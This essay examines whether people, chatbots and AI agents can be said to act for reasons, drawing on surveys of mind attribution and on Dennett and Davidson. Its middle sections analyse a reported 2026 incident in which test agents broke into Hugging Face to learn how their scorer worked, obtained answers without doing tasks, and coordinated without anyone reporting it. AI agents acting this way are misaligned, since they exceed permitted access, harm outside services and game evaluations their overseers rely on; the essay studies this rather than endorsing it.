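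We can find out which sense a speaker intends by asking what would make her take the remark back. A flat battery doesn't prove the driver wrong, since she never thought the car had wishes. If the agent turned out to run tests at random, its owner would have to stop using her remark to predict what it does. An owner who meant the remark as a claim of fact would also have to give it up if nothing in the agent amounted to wanting, even if her predictions always came true.

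We can't tell from a person's predictions alone whether she believes a robot has a mind. On one reading of Dennett's intentional stance, two people who ascribe the same beliefs and desires to a robot will expect the same behaviour from it, even if only one of them thinks the robot really has them. Datteri (2025) notes that few studies of how people interact with robots are designed to find out whether people believe the robots have minds.

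### Shapes, robots and chatbots

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of moving shapes, such as triangles and circles. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes how viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape in the film. One proposed explanation for this readiness to see motives is that our ancestors lost little by mistaking a bush for a predator, but could die if they failed to recognize a real one.

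A viewer who thinks that a triangle in an animated film is chasing a circle may correctly predict where the triangle will go next. But the triangle goes there because the filmmakers moved it, so a successful prediction doesn't show that the triangle has a motive. Language models call for similar caution because they learned from text in which people expressed their own motives, although nobody chooses a model's words one by one as an animator places a triangle.

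Researchers can study how people explain a robot's behaviour in their own words. Someone might say that a robot turned left "because the door was blocked" or "because it thought the door was blocked". Both explanations give a reason, but only the second explicitly ascribes a belief. According to *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019), such explanations show that people infer mental states in robots. An advantage of this evidence is that researchers don't have to ask people outright whether robots have minds. But it doesn't show how seriously people mean what they say, since a driver might also explain her car's behaviour by what it wants.

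Researchers who survey people about chatbots usually ask directly about mental states. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) analyses the answers of 410 adults in the United States, recruited in July and August 2024. The participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for the ten states related to intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and deciding, and 12 for the ten related to experience, such as fear, hope and guilt.

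Participants also rated whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and 43 per cent chose the lowest rating, "clearly does not". In an earlier survey, which Colombatto and Fleming published in 2024, 33 per cent did. The later participants also took a quiz, but those who took it before giving their ratings rated consciousness slightly higher, so the quiz probably doesn't explain why more people chose the lowest rating. Still, two surveys 13 months apart are not enough to establish a trend.

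The high ratings for planning and deciding don't show that people think ChatGPT has reasons. None of the 20 items was about wanting, intending or acting for a reason, and someone could give ChatGPT 90 for planning just because it writes good holiday plans, as they could give a pocket calculator 100 for arithmetic because it gets sums right.

Participants' ratings of ChatGPT were related to how they behaved in the quiz. They judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer presented as ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. Those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence more highly took the advice more often, while those who ascribed more experience to it took the advice slightly less often. The advice actually came from people who had done the quiz before, and it was right about as often as the participants' own first answers, so following it didn't improve their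 scores.

People's impressions also depend on how a chatbot talks. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a model's reflections on its own thinking and its expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. For some respondents, the same cue made the model seem less conscious. If developers trained a model to write "I might be wrong" more often, many people would presumably see more of a mind in it, even if nothing else changed.

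*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that people who know AI systems better ascribe more consciousness to them. They may have better evidence, or they may have had more conversations full of cues that suggest consciousness. Specialists are much more sceptical. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious. They also cite a later survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1 per cent that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024. But a specialist can deny that a machine is conscious and still think that it acts for reasons, so these surveys don't show whether specialists ascribe reasons to machines.

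A 2022 survey asked language-technology researchers whether a model trained only on text could understand language. They disagreed, but perhaps only about what understanding is. Two researchers could expect exactly the same performance from such a model and still give opposite answers if one thinks understanding is an ability and the other thinks it requires experience of the world.

### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

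In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave their goal as stealing test solutions, which was a natural assumption. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked.

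Their evidence was mostly what the agents had written. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. AI programs read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and listed every motive that each agent expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
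| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the programs had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These motives are not always easy to separate, because an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt either for its solution or for clues about the scorer. The investigators also had no time to check the classifications closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

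What the agents did is better evidence than this count. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and within hours of starting to cooperate, they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. If they had needed only the answers, they could have stopped there. They carried on because they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers they had got in the wrong way. They had read about such a check in a paper describing the test, but as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version didn't include it.

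The agents spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. A causal explanation might start from the impossible tasks and the training that had made the agents persistent. This would explain why they tried so many things they weren't supposed to do, but not why they carried on after finding the answers. Since there was no check to cause this, the cause must have been something in the agents, presumably a state that represented the scorer as checking their work.

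A complete causal account would include this state, so it wouldn't compete with the explanation by reasons. But if it described the state only as a list of numbers, nobody could tell from it that the agents were worried about a scorer. The explanation by reasons also lets us predict what the agents would have done in other circumstances. If they had read in a message they trusted that the scorer looked only at answers, most would presumably have handed in their answers and stopped. If they had merely acquired a habit of breaking into things, the message would have made no difference. The investigators couldn't test this on the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

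The choice between the two motives also matters in practice, because protecting the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

### What the investigators are committed to

Wijk and colleagues cautiously write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer, and call what they found in the transcripts "apparent reasoning". But they can't be using a mere figure of speech, because they consider another motive and reject it as less important. People who call a car with a flat battery lazy don't investigate whether it had a different motive.

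At a minimum, they have to hold that the agents represented the scorer in some way and that this helped to produce the attack. They don't have to hold that the agents were conscious or understood why OpenAI wanted to test them. But their explanation seems to attribute to the agents the belief that Davidson requires for acting for a reason. A follower of Davidson who accepts it can therefore deny that the agents had reasons only by denying that the agents wanted to pass, or that this desire and the belief caused the attack in the right way.

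One of the investigators goes further in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, calling it "silly to not talk about agents as having motives and goals". She accepts that some of what the agents did, such as joining in, may have been habit. OpenAI's own report suggests that they had already left messages for one another in this way during training, and that training may have rewarded it. But training can't have rewarded the whole plan, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training.

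The agents also seemed to weigh the risks of helping against the benefits. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One planned a risky experiment for this purpose but called it off after estimating that the experiment was more likely to spoil the agent's own task than to teach the group anything new. A habit of helping wouldn't normally depend on such an estimate. As the investigators acknowledge, the agents may still have helped one another mainly because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate on other tasks.

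### Whether to stop talking this way

Freire and colleagues think that talk of this kind often misleads. Writing that ChatGPT "says" Paris is the capital of France presents it as a speaker, and readers may then expect of it what they expect of human speakers. Experts can also beg the question by describing a system in words that imply the understanding in dispute. This matters more for chatbots than for triangles, since people act on chatbots' output.

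Their best-known example is ELIZA, an early chatbot that many users credited with empathy although it followed very simple rules. Cappelen and Dever point out that this impression soon disappears in conversation with ELIZA, but not with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that a better performance could simply produce a stronger illusion. That is possible, but an impression that survives efforts to dispel it is still better evidence than one that doesn't. If Heider and Simmel's viewers could have put a wall in the triangle's way, they would have seen at once that it didn't respond.

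Freire and colleagues offer the alternative term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. This describes the coding agent fairly well when it works as intended. It fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face less well, because nobody had given them the goal of finding out how the scorer worked, and their instructions ruled out other ways of getting the answer. Even if we say their objectives were still grounded in training that people had designed, that only explains where the goal came from. To predict what the agents would do next, we need to know what the goal was.

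People who refuse to talk about motives risk losing such predictions. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, admits that he had doubted stories about AI systems conspiring to cheat, because it seemed silly for an agent to commit a serious crime to do well in a test when it could accept a lower score. Part of his mistake was to assume that the agents would care about a test only as much as a sensible person would. To predict what they would do, he needed to ascribe a motive to them without a person's sense of proportion.

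The same goes for how agents treat one another. Patel and Cotra both think that developers could train agents to cooperate far more than people do, or to compete, by choosing what to reward. Wijk and colleagues found that only a few agents considered alerting anyone outside the group, and none did. Someone who predicted the agents' behavior by imagining 1,200 human strangers would probably have expected at least one to report the others.

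Freire and colleagues recommend describing specific capacities, which needn't mean giving up talk of motives. The shop owner could say that the agent reruns the tests whenever a change might have broken something, but not when it has only corrected a comment, and anyone could check this. To her friend she will probably still say that it wanted to be sure, which does little harm unless she concludes that it will also worry about her customers.
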